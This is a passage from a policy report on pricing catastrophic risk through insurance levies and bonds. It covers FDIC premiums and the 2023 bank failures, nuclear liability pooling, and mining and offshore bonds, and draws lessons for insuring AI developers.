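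In a European Central Bank working paper, Oosthuizen and Zalla estimate the effects of adjusting premiums for risk. In their model, banks can exploit deposit insurance by offering depositors higher interest rates, which makes failure more likely. A policymaker decides what share of deposits to insure and what to charge the banks. With risk-adjusted premiums, the share of banks that fail each year falls from 0.66% to 0.16%, and the policymaker can raise the insured share of deposits by 3 percentage points. Among the roughly 4,400 insured American banks, the lower failure rate would mean about 7 failures a year instead of 29.

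The fall in failures was calculated with a model, not observed in real banks. The model was calibrated using American survey data on household finances and FDIC data from 2001 to 2020. The comparison was between risk-adjusted premiums and a system that charges banks nothing in advance and bills taxpayers after a crisis, so it does not show how much a risk-based levy would improve on a flat one.

In the model, premiums help only if the policymaker collects them from surviving banks after the year's results are clear. Collecting them beforehand leaves banks with less money to meet withdrawals, and more banks fail.

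### Three bank failures in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 and First Republic Bank on 1 May, all among the largest bank failures in American history. Examiners had rated all three fairly well into their final year. Regulators' reviews after the failures show that the Federal Reserve rated SVB satisfactory until the summer of 2022, when it marked the bank down chiefly for weak management. Signature kept its overall rating of 2, where 1 is the best possible, until the weekend it failed. First Republic had a 2 from 2018 until the end, according to Reg Report's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years* (2023), and examiners raised its liquidity rating to 1 in 2021.

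The FDIC has not published what the three banks paid, but even premiums at the highest rate would have been small compared with the losses. SVB had about $209 billion of assets, and its premiums were charged on a base of roughly $195 billion. At the 2022 maximum rate of 30 basis points, before adjustments, it would have paid about $585 million a year. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure had cost $17.8 billion, or about 30 years of premiums at that rate.

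The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) estimated the loss from Signature Bank at $0.9 billion. The FDIC initially expected First Republic's failure to cost about $13 billion.

Much of the loss from SVB and Signature arose because the government protected all deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit, for fear that runs would spread to other banks. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warns that this can create moral hazard, because banks and large depositors may come to expect rescue.

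The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors through a special assessment. It charged every bank the same rate, but only on the uninsured deposits above $5 billion that its banking group held at the end of 2022. This exempted most small banks and left 114 groups to pay. The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter for seven quarters and 2.97 for the eighth. A group with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid the rate on $100 billion of them, which comes to about $265 million over the two years.

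The FDIC based the charge on uninsured deposits because banks with many of them had gained most from the rescue. Some commenters had asked for a charge more closely tied to risk, and one argued that the very largest banks had not benefited and would pay too much. Because the FDIC used deposits from a past date, banks could not shrink their bills by moving money, but the charge also came too late to discourage them from relying on uninsured deposits before the failures.

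The FDIC had trouble estimating the total even after the banks had failed. It put the recoverable loss at $15.8 billion in May 2023, $16.3 billion that November and $19.2 billion by March 2024. By September 2025 the estimate had fallen to $16.7 billion, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection*. That last figure assumed that the FDIC would lose a $1.71 billion claim brought by the successor to SVB's parent company. Williams (2026), in *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*, reports that a federal judge ruled for the FDIC on 28 August 2026, finding that the parent's managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety. If the ruling becomes final and the FDIC has collected too much, it will deduct the excess from the banks' regular premiums.

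### What the scorecard missed

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term, government-backed bonds. Few doubted that the bonds would be repaid, but they lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. First Republic had a similar problem with low-interest, long-term loans. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had missed opportunities to lower some of First Republic's ratings earlier (FDIC OIG, 2023).

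The large-bank scorecard took little account of such losses. Accounting rules let banks leave many unrealized bond losses out of the capital figure that the scorecard uses. Interest-rate risk enters mainly through the S in CAMELS, which counts for 10% of the average rating. For the invented $50 billion bank in the previous section, downgrading that component alone from 2 to 5 would raise the yearly bill from $29.1 million to $31.4 million. Examiners who were that worried would probably downgrade other components too, but the formula does not require it.

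Uninsured deposits also had little effect on premiums. Banks score better for holding "core" deposits, which are supposed to be stable, and these include uninsured current accounts as well as insured ones. The measure of liquid assets assumes that 5% of insured deposits and 10% of uninsured ones would be withdrawn quickly. According to California's banking regulator, SVB's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits.

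The FDIC could have used its discretion to raise a bank's score, but only if its staff had recognized the danger in time. It had far fuller records of past failures than most insurers of rare disasters can expect to have, but most of those banks had failed because of bad loans, so the scorecard gives heavy weight to risky and troubled assets. More records of the same kind would have helped the FDIC rank banks by the quality of their loans, but would have taught it little about how fast depositors could leave a bank whose bonds had lost value. The FDIC could still protect the depositors in 2023 because it had a fund and the power to bill the surviving banks afterwards.

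## Sharing the cost of a disaster among reactor operators

American nuclear power relies on billing firms after a disaster even more than deposit insurance does. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps reactor operators' liability to the public for an accident, and in return requires them to arrange in advance how they would pay. Insurance covers the first $500 million of damage. Above that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the bill, whichever reactor had the accident.

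### The layers of money

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, lists the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025. In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still required the same $500 million of insurance.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurers, in return for yearly premiums from the operator | $500 million per site |
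| Retrospective premiums | Every operator, after an accident | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | Every operator, if damage may exceed the two layers above | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The operators' total liability is therefore limited to about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives $15.5 billion, which excludes the surcharge.

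One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the site insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. The $500 million limit applies to the policy's whole lifetime, so each claim leaves less for later ones.

The pool relies on the operators' obligation to pay the retrospective premiums and holds no fund for them. The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and one at San Onofre in California that closed in 1992 but is still in the pool. Each reactor that leaves the pool reduces the potential cover for the public by $158 million.

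NRC rules also cap an operator's annual payments at about $24.7 million per reactor for each accident. The amounts rise with inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society. If victims' claims fall due faster than the premiums arrive, the NRC must ask Congress to advance the money or, if Congress has approved it, borrow from the Treasury. The operators then repay the advance with interest.

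If damages exceed the limit, the president must send Congress a compensation plan. The law then commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. This is weaker than a backstop, a government promise to pay the losses that firms and insurers don't cover, because a future Congress would decide how much to pay and could try to recover some of it from the industry.

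### A $10 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to $100 million each. Because of the yearly cap, the operators need just over four years to pay it.

| | Each reactor | All 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 4, each year | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion |
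| Year 5 | $1.1 million | $0.11 billion |
| Total | $100 million | $9.5 billion |

A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion in total, paying almost $500 million a year at first. The company that had the accident would owe $100 million, the same as any other company with one reactor. It would also lose its plant, but it would pay for only about 1% of the harm it had done to other people.

If the damage were $20 billion, the operators would pay the maximum of $158 million per reactor over seven years, leaving about $3.7 billion for Congress to address.

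The operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That was roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. According to the NRC, cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. So the insured layer has worked in a real emergency, but nobody knows whether the owners of nearly a hundred reactors would pay billions of dollars on time for someone else's accident.

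### Strict liability and channelling

Under strict liability, an operator must pay for an accident even if it was not careless. In the United States, operators give up most of their legal defences, such as the argument that they took reasonable care, only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires both a large release of radiation and substantial damage outside the plant. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. If an accident does not qualify, victims depend on ordinary state law.

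Channelling directs all claims to the operator, even when a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. In most countries with nuclear liability laws, victims cannot sue the supplier. In the United States they can, but the result is much the same because the operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums cover the supplier's liability.

Trout, who proposes similar rules for AI, argues that exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to an industry. Suppose an operator, a reactor designer and a valve maker each bought $500 million of cover from the same insurers. One accident could then cost those insurers $1.5 billion, so they would probably offer each company less. If only the operator is liable, they can put everything they are willing to risk behind one policy. Similarly, American property and liability policies outside the nuclear pool exclude nuclear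 accidents because the Price-Anderson system already covers them.

The drawback is that the valve maker no longer has to fear damages, because a supplier whose mistake causes a disaster pays nothing towards the victims' compensation. Operators can still demand good parts, and the NRC makes suppliers report defects in components that matter for safety.

### Whether the limit is a subsidy

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the risk of damage above it. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is, and estimates vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the prices insurers charged for limited cover. They put the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the limit Congress set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about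 $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, which is less than 1% of the cost of generating electricity at a new plant.

For 95 reactors, the highest of these estimates would total about $2 billion a year and the lowest $57 million. All three predate the present limit and the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then worth nearly $70 billion, or more than four times the American limit.

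Defenders of the cap reply that an operator couldn't pay more than its assets anyway, so victims are better off with a guaranteed $16.3 billion than with an unlimited claim against a utility worth much less. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1978, when it upheld the cap partly because the Act gave victims a surer way to be paid. Trout applies the defenders' argument to AI, provided that the cap is well above what a developer could pay and insurance is compulsory.

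That is a good answer to the charge that the Act cheats victims, but it doesn't show that there is no subsidy. An operator with one reactor can owe at most about $166 million in retrospective premiums and surcharge, which may be far less than it could afford. The system makes much more money available than one company has, but it may also leave that company paying less for its own accident than it would lose in bankruptcy.

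### Which payments depend on risk

A company's retrospective premium depends only on how many reactors it has, so the company owes no more for a reactor near a city than for one in a remote area.

Suppose the $10 billion accident above had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, and the operator could halve that chance for $300,000 a year. Expected damage to the public would fall by $500,000 a year, so the spending would be worthwhile. But the operator's own expected retrospective premium for that accident would fall by only $5,000. Its main financial reason to spend the money would be to protect its plant and business.

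Site insurance premiums do reflect how safe a plant is. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) adjusts each premium by an Engineering Rating Factor, which depends on what its engineers find when they inspect the plant. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* explains that these inspections also lead to recommendations for preventing losses. The engineers examine matters likely to produce claims from outsiders and workers, including radiation protection and what the plant releases into its surroundings. Because large nuclear losses are so rare, ANI cannot derive the factor from accident records, as a car insurer would, and its engineers have to judge how an accident might happen.

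John Gudgel's 2022 dissertation on insurers as private regulators, one of Trout's main sources on the industry, found that the factor broadly matches the safety ratings of the NRC and of the industry's own inspectors. This is some of the best evidence that outsiders can score a firm's safety without many losses to learn from. However, ANI keeps in close touch with both organizations to avoid duplicating their work, so the three ratings aren't independent. Their agreement also doesn't prove that any of them can predict a disaster.

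In 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither the NRC nor the industry's inspectors had discovered it.

The factor also has little effect on an operator's finances. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power for $40 per megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million in revenue a year. If a poor inspection raised a $1.1 million premium by 30%, the operator would pay an extra $330,000, or about 0.1% of that revenue, so the inspectors' recommendations probably matter more than the higher premium.

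### Pressure from other operators

After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, rate each plant from 1 (best) to 5. The industry's chief executives learn one another's ratings at private meetings, but INPO does not publish the ratings because it wants operators to admit problems freely.

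INPO's greatest power may be its access to the people who can dismiss a plant's managers. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, in which Philadelphia Electric ignored repeated warnings. INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The NRC had shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

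INPO's ratings also affect the cost of insuring the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require operators to carry insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) currently sells this insurance to operators. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, so its members pay for one another's losses. It requires them to belong to INPO and uses INPO's ratings to set premiums.

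NEIL can also demand a retrospective premium of up to ten times a member's yearly premium. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, reports that NEIL has never used this power. Each member must still have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, because in any scheme that collects money after a loss, some members may be unable to pay.

Operators have stronger reasons to watch one another than the Price-Anderson payments. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors, including those of companies uninvolved in the accident. An American operator that feared a similar shutdown would have far more at stake than the $158 million per reactor it could owe under Price-Anderson. Trout attributes the success of the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action.

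American plants became more reliable in the decades after 1979, and Trout cites researchers who found INPO very effective. But the NRC was tightening its rules in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The companies also had unusual reasons to cooperate. Most were local monopolies in the 1980s, so an operator could help another run its plant better without losing customers to it.

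### A formula for nuclear suppliers

In 2007 Congress told the Department of Energy to charge nuclear suppliers according to their risk. The charge would pay for American membership of an international treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. If a member country has a serious accident, it covers roughly the first $460 million of damage (at 2014 exchange rates), and the other members then contribute to a common fund. The treaty protects suppliers from potentially unlimited claims abroad, so Congress decided that American suppliers, rather than taxpayers, should pay the American share.

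Suppliers would pay only after an accident abroad that required money from the fund. Section 934 of the Energy Independence and Security Act required the department to divide the cost among them using a "risk-informed assessment formula". The department's proposal in the Federal Register (2014) estimated the American share at about $70 million when the treaty came into force, and about $150 million if all 30 countries with nuclear power joined.

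The department defined a supplier's risk as the likelihood that its goods or services would contribute to an accident and expose the supplier to claims. It offered two ways to calculate that risk.

One was based on what a company had sold to foreign nuclear sites. The department divided products into primary items, which it thought more likely to contribute to a serious accident, and secondary items, and counted primary ones double:

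**risk exposure = 2 × sales of primary items + sales of secondary items**

A supplier would pay a share of the bill equal to its share of the industry's total exposure. In the department's example, a company that has sold $4 million of primary items and $2 million of secondary ones has an exposure of $10 million. If the industry's total is $500 million, the company pays 2% of a $150 million bill, or $3 million.

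The other method first divided the bill between four parts of the industry:

| Sector | Share of the bill | Measure of each supplier's size |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that supplied whole plants | 50% | Number of plants |
| Equipment and technology | 25% | Sales |
| Nuclear material and its transport | 15% | Quantity |
| Services | 10% | Sales |

Within each sector, anything connected with a reactor or a plant for reprocessing used fuel counted double. If a company had supplied one reactor and its sector's weighted total was 50, it would pay 2/50 of the sector's $75 million, which again comes to $3 million.

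The department had no statistical model for these weights and said it had relied on its knowledge of the industry's history. It had asked companies for their views in 2010, but they were reluctant to put a number on the risk of any product or sector. Because a formula needs numbers, the department chose its own and invited anyone who disagreed to suggest better ones.

The suppliers objected to nearly every part of the method. CIGNL represented seven large companies, including Westinghouse, Bechtel and GE Hitachi. It wrote in *Comments of Contractors International Group on Nuclear Liability* (2015) that the method "does not appear to be well-informed, much less risk-informed". It argued that a proper method would trace how serious accidents could happen and charge the most to the suppliers of whatever was most likely to cause the worst ones.

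They also objected to using sales as a measure of danger. Under the product formula, a company that sold $2 million of primary items would have an exposure of $4 million, while one that sold $40 million of secondary items would have an exposure of $40 million. The second company would pay ten times as much even though the department considered its products less dangerous. A Senate committee had already warned that the price of a nuclear product was not necessarily related to its hazard.

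The data were poor too. The department wanted records of some sales going back to 1960, and estimated that a company could compile its first report in 100 hours. The suppliers called this unrealistic, since many records had disappeared after decades of mergers and bankruptcies. A company that had kept good records would also pay more than a rival that had thrown its records away.

The suppliers and the department also disagreed about how many firms should pay and how much each could be charged. The suppliers said the department expected to bill only about 25 companies, although an NRC inspection programme for suppliers covered about 600. They wanted a limit of $5 million per company, while the department had suggested $25 million. With 25 companies, a $5 million limit would raise at most $125 million, less than the possible bill of $150 million. Because the law required suppliers to pay the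 whole amount, the department's proposal let it charge more even after every company had reached the limit.

Some of these objections were self-serving. Several companies wanted Congress to reconsider whether suppliers should pay at all, and the industry complained both that the Department of Energy lacked data and that collecting it would be a burden. In 2016 the department proposed a form to collect the missing data. CIGNL replied that it was unclear how such financial data could produce a formula based on risk. The department's *Section 934 Report* (2018) announced that the form was on hold to spare companies the work, and that officials would look for data elsewhere and publish a revised proposal.

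They do not appear to have done so. According to the American Action Forum (2024), the spring 2024 regulatory agenda still classed the rule as a "long-term action". In May 2025, the Department of Energy's page for the rule had nothing newer than the 2018 report.

The task may have been possible despite the delay. Nuclear engineers have long had methods for estimating which failures are most likely to lead to an accident, and the department could have commissioned a study that used them. It also had little reason to hurry, because suppliers would owe nothing until an accident happened abroad. But the department could not defend even a choice between counting a product once and counting it twice, although engineers understood the products it was trying to rank and the bill to be shared was at most about $150 million.

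## Requiring security in advance: environmental bonds

A levy collected after an accident depends on firms still existing to pay it. Mining and oil regulators avoid this problem by requiring financial assurance, the general term for environmental bonds and other security that a firm provides in advance for its own obligations. Clean-up is expensive, earns a company nothing, and falls due when the mine or well has stopped bringing in money.

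### From estimate to release

The process has five steps.

1. **The regulator defines the work.** As GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) describes, an American coal company must submit a clean-up plan before it can get a permit. It must restore roughly the original shape of the land, replant it, and show that the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas.
2. **The regulator estimates the cost.** The relevant figure is what the government would spend if it had to do the work itself.
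3. **The company provides security** for that amount.
4. **The regulator keeps the security under review.** It can ask for more if costs rise, and can claim the money if the company refuses to do the work or cannot do it.
5. **The regulator releases the security** once the company has finished.

Companies can provide security in several forms:

| Instrument | Who stands behind it | Main weakness |
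|---|---|---|
| Cash or a dedicated account | The company, which pays in advance | Ties up money the company could use elsewhere |
| Letter of credit | A bank, which promises to pay on demand | Uses up some of the company's ability to borrow |
| Surety bond | A surety company, which pays if the firm defaults | The surety may itself fail |
| Insurance | An insurer, which pays for specified events | Exclusions and disputes over claims |
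| Third-party guarantee | Often the parent company | The parent may fail at the same time |
| Self-bond | Only the company itself | Little use in a bankruptcy |

A surety bond is more like a loan than an insurance policy, because the surety can demand its money back from the company after paying the regulator. Catastrophe bonds are a different instrument, in which investors lose money if a disaster happens.

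### The price of a bond on an oil platform

A hypothetical company owns one platform in the Gulf of Mexico and must eventually remove it and plug its wells. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) sets the security for offshore leases, and the federal offshore safety bureau estimates removal and plugging costs from what companies have spent. The safety bureau's records covered about 1,176 wells, 258 structures and 338 pipeline segments, according to BOEM's *Risk Management, Financial Assurance and Loss Prevention Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023).

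The safety bureau publishes three estimates for each facility, P50, P70 and P90, which have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of covering the full cost. Suppose these are $30 million, $40 million and $60 million for this platform. If BOEM requires the P70 amount, the company needs a $40 million bond, which has a 30% chance of being too small.

The surety sets its price mainly by the company's credit. It charges a yearly premium and may also demand collateral, which companies usually provide through a letter of credit that costs about 1.75% a year. BOEM's 2023 figures imply these yearly costs for the $40 million bond:

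| Company's credit rating | Premium | Collateral | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to A− | 0.5–1% | None | $200,000–$400,000 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 1–2% | 10% | $470,000–$870,000 |
| BB+ to B− | 2–3% | 25–35% | $975,000–$1.4 million |
| CCC+ or lower | 5–7% | 50–75% | $2.4–3.3 million |

The weakest company pays nearly 17 times as much as the strongest to secure the same platform, because weaker companies default more often. Between 1981 and 2020, 0.24% of companies rated BBB− defaulted within a year, compared with 6.52% of those rated B− and 28.3% of those rated CCC or lower.

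The price therefore depends on the size of the obligation and the company's chance of default, but hardly at all on its chance of an accident. A company can reduce the bond it needs by plugging idle wells early, but not by training its crew better to prevent blowouts, because the cost of removing the platform stays the same. A rich owner also pays less for a bond than a poor one, even if the rich owner's platform is worse run.

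A separate federal rule requires offshore operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million for an oil spill, depending mainly on how much oil their worst possible spill would release. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 cost BP more than $60 billion.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The federal coal-mining law of 1977 lets states accept a self-bond, a company's promise to pay for clean-up from its own finances. Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. Together they had pledged $2.3 billion of self-bonds, according to the campaign group WORC's *Now is the time to end self bonding*.

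In May 2016 the head of the federal coal regulator recommended that states accept no new self-bonds (Insurance Journal, 2016), and the agency issued formal advice that August. Peabody and Arch replaced their self-bonds with conventional ones when they came out of bankruptcy, so the public escaped the worst outcome. But the states had been relying on the companies to reorganize successfully, and security is supposed to remove the risk that they won't.

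GAO found that regulators struggled to judge a coal company's financial health, decide whether it qualified for self-bonding, and replace its self-bond once it no longer qualified. Replacing the bond may be the hardest of these, because a company loses the right to guarantee itself when its finances weaken, which is also when sureties charge the most or refuse to cover it. Falling demand for coal had weakened all three companies at once, so a regulator with many self-bonds might have had to replace most of them in the same year.

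GAO asked Congress to consider ending self-bonding for coal. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land, had ended it for hard-rock mines in 2001 after similar bankruptcies, according to Courthouse News.

### Offshore wells and credit ratings

Offshore regulators also let financially strong companies avoid posting security for the full cost of clean-up. In 2015 GAO found that bonds and other assurances covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in offshore clean-up liabilities. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009.

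Until 2024 BOEM decided who needed extra security by considering five criteria, only one of which, a company's record of complying with the law, directly concerned how the company behaved. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024) replaced all five with two financial tests. It exempted a company if it had a credit rating of at least BBB−, or if the oil and gas left in its lease was worth at least three times the clean-up cost. In the second case, BOEM expected that if the owner failed, another company would buy the lease and take on the clean-up.

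BOEM had some evidence for relying on ratings. It examined 276 North American oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2015 and mid-2021, and none had been rated BBB− or better in the previous ten years. However, 77% had no rating a year before they failed. BOEM planned to treat unrated companies as high-risk unless their audited accounts or reserves showed otherwise.

The rule would have required $6.9 billion of new security, but BOEM never demanded it. Industry associations and several states sued in June 2024. In April 2025 the new administration and the plaintiffs jointly asked the court to pause the case, and in March 2026 the government proposed a much weaker rule. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) estimates the effects:

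| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating that exempts a company | BBB− | BB− |
| Can a former owner's good rating exempt the current owner? | No | Yes |
| Clean-up estimate used | P70 | P50 |
| Total security required | $7.0 billion | $798 million |
| Yearly cost of that security | $567 million | $59 million |

Most of the reduction comes from counting former owners' liability. A company that sells an offshore lease remains liable for removing whatever was there when it sold, so BOEM argues that former owners serve the same purpose as a surety. IPAA (2026), an oil producers' association writing with other industry groups, argues that taxpayers have paid very little as a result.

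That is a good argument that taxpayers are protected, but a poor argument that the current owner has the right incentives, because if the owner fails, the bill goes to a company that no longer runs the platform. Chevron has pointed to a potential liability of about $2 billion for other owners' defaults, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. In its own 2023 analysis, BOEM had considered a similar combination of a BB− threshold and exemptions based on former owners, and named moral hazard as a possible drawback. Former owners also do not have to remove anything built after they sold.

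The lower credit threshold has a smaller effect, but BOEM's calculation for it is a rare example of a regulator comparing the price of security with the expected loss. Companies rated BB+, BB or BB− hold about $327 million of the affected liabilities. BOEM multiplied the liabilities at each rating by that rating's yearly default rate and got a total expected loss of $1.6 million a year. Securing the liabilities would cost $13.7 million a year, more than eight times as much, which BOEM called an unjustifiable burden.

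The comparison depends on using one-year default rates. Clean-up may be decades away, and about 16% of companies rated BB− defaulted within ten years in the historical figures BOEM used in 2023. BOEM reviews companies at least once a year and can demand security when their finances worsen, but a failing company may be unable to buy a bond by then.

Public comments on the proposal closed in May 2026, and the government does not appear to have finalized it by early December. In July the Interior Department merged BOEM with the other offshore bureau. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports criticism that the merger reversed reforms made after Deepwater Horizon.

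### Onshore bonds from the 1950s

For decades, a company drilling on federal land could cover all its wells in a state with a single $25,000 bond, or one lease with a $10,000 bond. These minimums dated from the 1950s and 1960s and, unlike the nuclear industry's payments, did not rise with inflation. If the statewide minimum had kept up with prices since 1951, it would now be roughly $300,000.

Sealing a conventional well typically costs $10,000 to $50,000, according to *BLM Moves to Subsidize Dirty Drilling, Cut Out the Public*, a criticism of the government's plans by the campaign group NRDC. At $30,000 per well, a company with 100 wells in one state would owe $3 million of work, secured by a $25,000 bond. It could save almost $3 million by abandoning the wells. A bond worth less than 1% of the obligation therefore gives drillers little reason to seal their wells, whereas stricter bonds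 have measurably changed how oil drillers behave.

In 2024 the BLM raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the agency also began reviewing whether each bond was adequate, and could require a larger one based on a company's finances, expected clean-up costs or history of violations. The scheme moved closer to a risk-based charge than the offshore rule because it considered past violations, which the offshore rule had just stopped doing.

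Many companies have not yet had to comply. The BLM moved the deadline for increasing existing statewide bonds from June 2026 to June 2027, and on 24 June 2026 it proposed restoring the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, says the BLM acknowledged small operators' concerns about the higher amounts.

### A formula for hard-rock mines

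Section 108(b) of the Superfund law of 1980 seemed to require security based on danger. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make certain industries prove that they could pay for cleaning up hazardous substances, with requirements "consistent with the degree and duration of risk". According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019), the EPA was supposed to choose the first industries by 1983 but did not choose hard-rock mining, which produces metals such as gold and copper, until 2009. It published a proposal in January 2017, after environmental groups had gone to court twice.

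Of these American schemes, the EPA's proposed formula came closest to charging firms for how dangerous their sites were. It would have calculated each mine's security from physical features, such as the size of its pits, waste heaps and tailings ponds, and from how much water would need treatment. An operator could have reduced the amount by showing that the mine had controls to prevent pollution.

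Two federal land agencies, several states and the mining industry objected that existing programmes and modern mining methods made the EPA's proposed financial assurance rule unnecessary. The EPA had found "abundant evidence" of continuing risks in 2017, but in February 2018, under a new administration, it accepted the objections and dropped the rule. The requirements would have cost the industry an estimated $111 million to $171 million a year, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Upholds US EPA Decision Not To Issue New Financial Assurance* (2019).

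Environmental groups sued, and the appeals court ruled for the EPA in July 2019. According to Justia's summary of *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019), the judges found the word "risk" ambiguous and accepted the EPA's view that it meant financial risk, not risk to health and the environment. They also found that the law did not require the EPA to regulate this industry.

The EPA could therefore consider how likely the public was to have to pay, rather than how much harm a mine might do. The judges deferred to the agency's reading of the law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a court might now reach its own view. A legislature that wants security to reflect danger would still do better to define risk in the law.

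### Which AI harms a bond could cover

A bond works when someone can estimate the cost of the obligation, the responsible party is known, and the work has a definite end. Removing an oil platform meets all three conditions, but treating polluted water from a mine may not, because the treatment can continue indefinitely. Treatment that costs $1 million a year forever requires a fund of $20 million if the money earns 5% a year, but $50 million if it earns 2%. GAO found that regulators had difficulty getting coal companies to provide more security when such costs arose unexpectedly.

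Some of an AI developer's possible obligations resemble the platform, but the most serious harms do not:

| Obligation or harm | Can someone estimate the cost? | Is the responsible party known? | Is there a definite end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bankrupt developer's services and securing or deleting its models | Roughly, from staff and computing costs | Yes | Yes, if no copies have leaked |
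| Investigating an incident and notifying the people affected | Within a range | Usually | Yes |
| Misuse of a model that anyone can download | No | Disputed, since others may have altered the model | No, because nobody can recall every copy |
| A pandemic or infrastructure attack that an AI system made possible | No | Probably disputed | No |

The first obligation is probably the best candidate for a bond. A bankrupt developer would have little money to protect its models from theft, and its creditors might want to sell them to the highest bidder. Suppose a regulator required a bond large enough to pay for guarding the models and winding down the services over two years, at $100 million a year. At BOEM's prices for companies rated BBB+ to BBB−, a $200 million bond would cost $2.4 million to $4.4 million a year. The regulator could estimate the size of the bond without knowing how likely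 the models were to cause a disaster.

A bond for the disaster itself would be far more expensive. Even at the lowest price in BOEM's table, a $1 trillion bond would cost $5 billion a year. That is five times the expected yearly harm from the hypothetical product with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Nobody could supply such a bond anyway. Oil & Gas 360 quoted a warning that the whole bonding industry could not cover even the $40 billion that offshore clean-up was then estimated to cost.

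Exempting companies with good credit would also make little sense for such a loss. The exemption is reasonable offshore, where a large oil company can easily afford to remove a platform. But a credit rating measures only how likely a company is to repay its debts, so an AI developer with an excellent rating could still be unable to pay a $1 trillion claim.

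## Whether charges scaled to risk make firms safer

The FDIC's records show how closely its premiums tracked risk, but not whether the premiums made banks more careful, because the system covered every insured bank at once, leaving no comparison group. The clearest evidence that firms respond to risk-based charges comes from American filling stations. One state switched from a flat fee to premiums based on the condition of each station's tanks, while two neighbouring states kept the flat fee.

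### Underground fuel tanks

Steel tanks rust underground, and the fuel that leaks out can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners of underground tanks to show that they could pay for a leak. They could buy at least $1 million of insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost.

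By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

Private insurers set premiums mainly by a tank's age, material, number of walls, contents and capacity, and by the site's past leaks. One large insurer charged these yearly prices per tank in 2004:

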